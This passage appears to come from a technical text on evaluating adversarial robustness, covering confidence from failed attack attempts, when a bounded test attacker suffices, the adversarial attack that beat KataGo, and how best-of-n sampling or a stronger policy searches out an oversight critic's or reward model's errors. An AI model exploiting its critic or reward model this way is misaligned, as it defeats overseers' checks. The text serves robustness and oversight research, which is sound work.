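More attempts with the same attacker only give a more precise estimate of that attacker's success rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a developer can be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds less than about 1% of the time, but a different attacker could succeed more often.

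### When a limited opponent may be enough

A developer could reasonably object that $F(x)$ is too strict a standard, because nobody will attack the deployed model with unlimited resources. If $Y_B$ contains only the attacks that real opponents could find, the relevant quantity is

$$\max_{y\in Y_B} f(x,y) \;\le\; F(x).$$

A test opponent can be good enough without being optimal if it searches more thoroughly than any real attacker. This argument is plausible for an internal tool with few users, limits on queries, and staff who can withdraw it after the first successful attack. It also applies to a reward model used for only a short training run, since training may end before the policy finds the reward model's worst errors.

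The comparison has to cover methods as well as the amount of computation. KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days against itself, which was the wrong kind of opponent. An attacker that needed about 20 GPU-days tricked it into passing.

An attacker's limited budget also offers little protection once someone better funded has found and shared an exploit. Human experts learned to carry out Wang and colleagues' second attack without a computer's help, and the attack worked against several other superhuman Go programs. The number of attempts matters too, because an attack that succeeds once in 10,000 tries will succeed about 100 times in a million.

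Publishing a model's weights lets attackers search for as long as they like, and cheaper computation expands $Y_B$ every year. In oversight, a deployed system may generate many answers and return the one its critic scores highest. Generating more answers or using a more capable policy then searches more thoroughly for the critic's mistakes, so a critic that passed its tests against last year's policy may fail even without an outside attacker.
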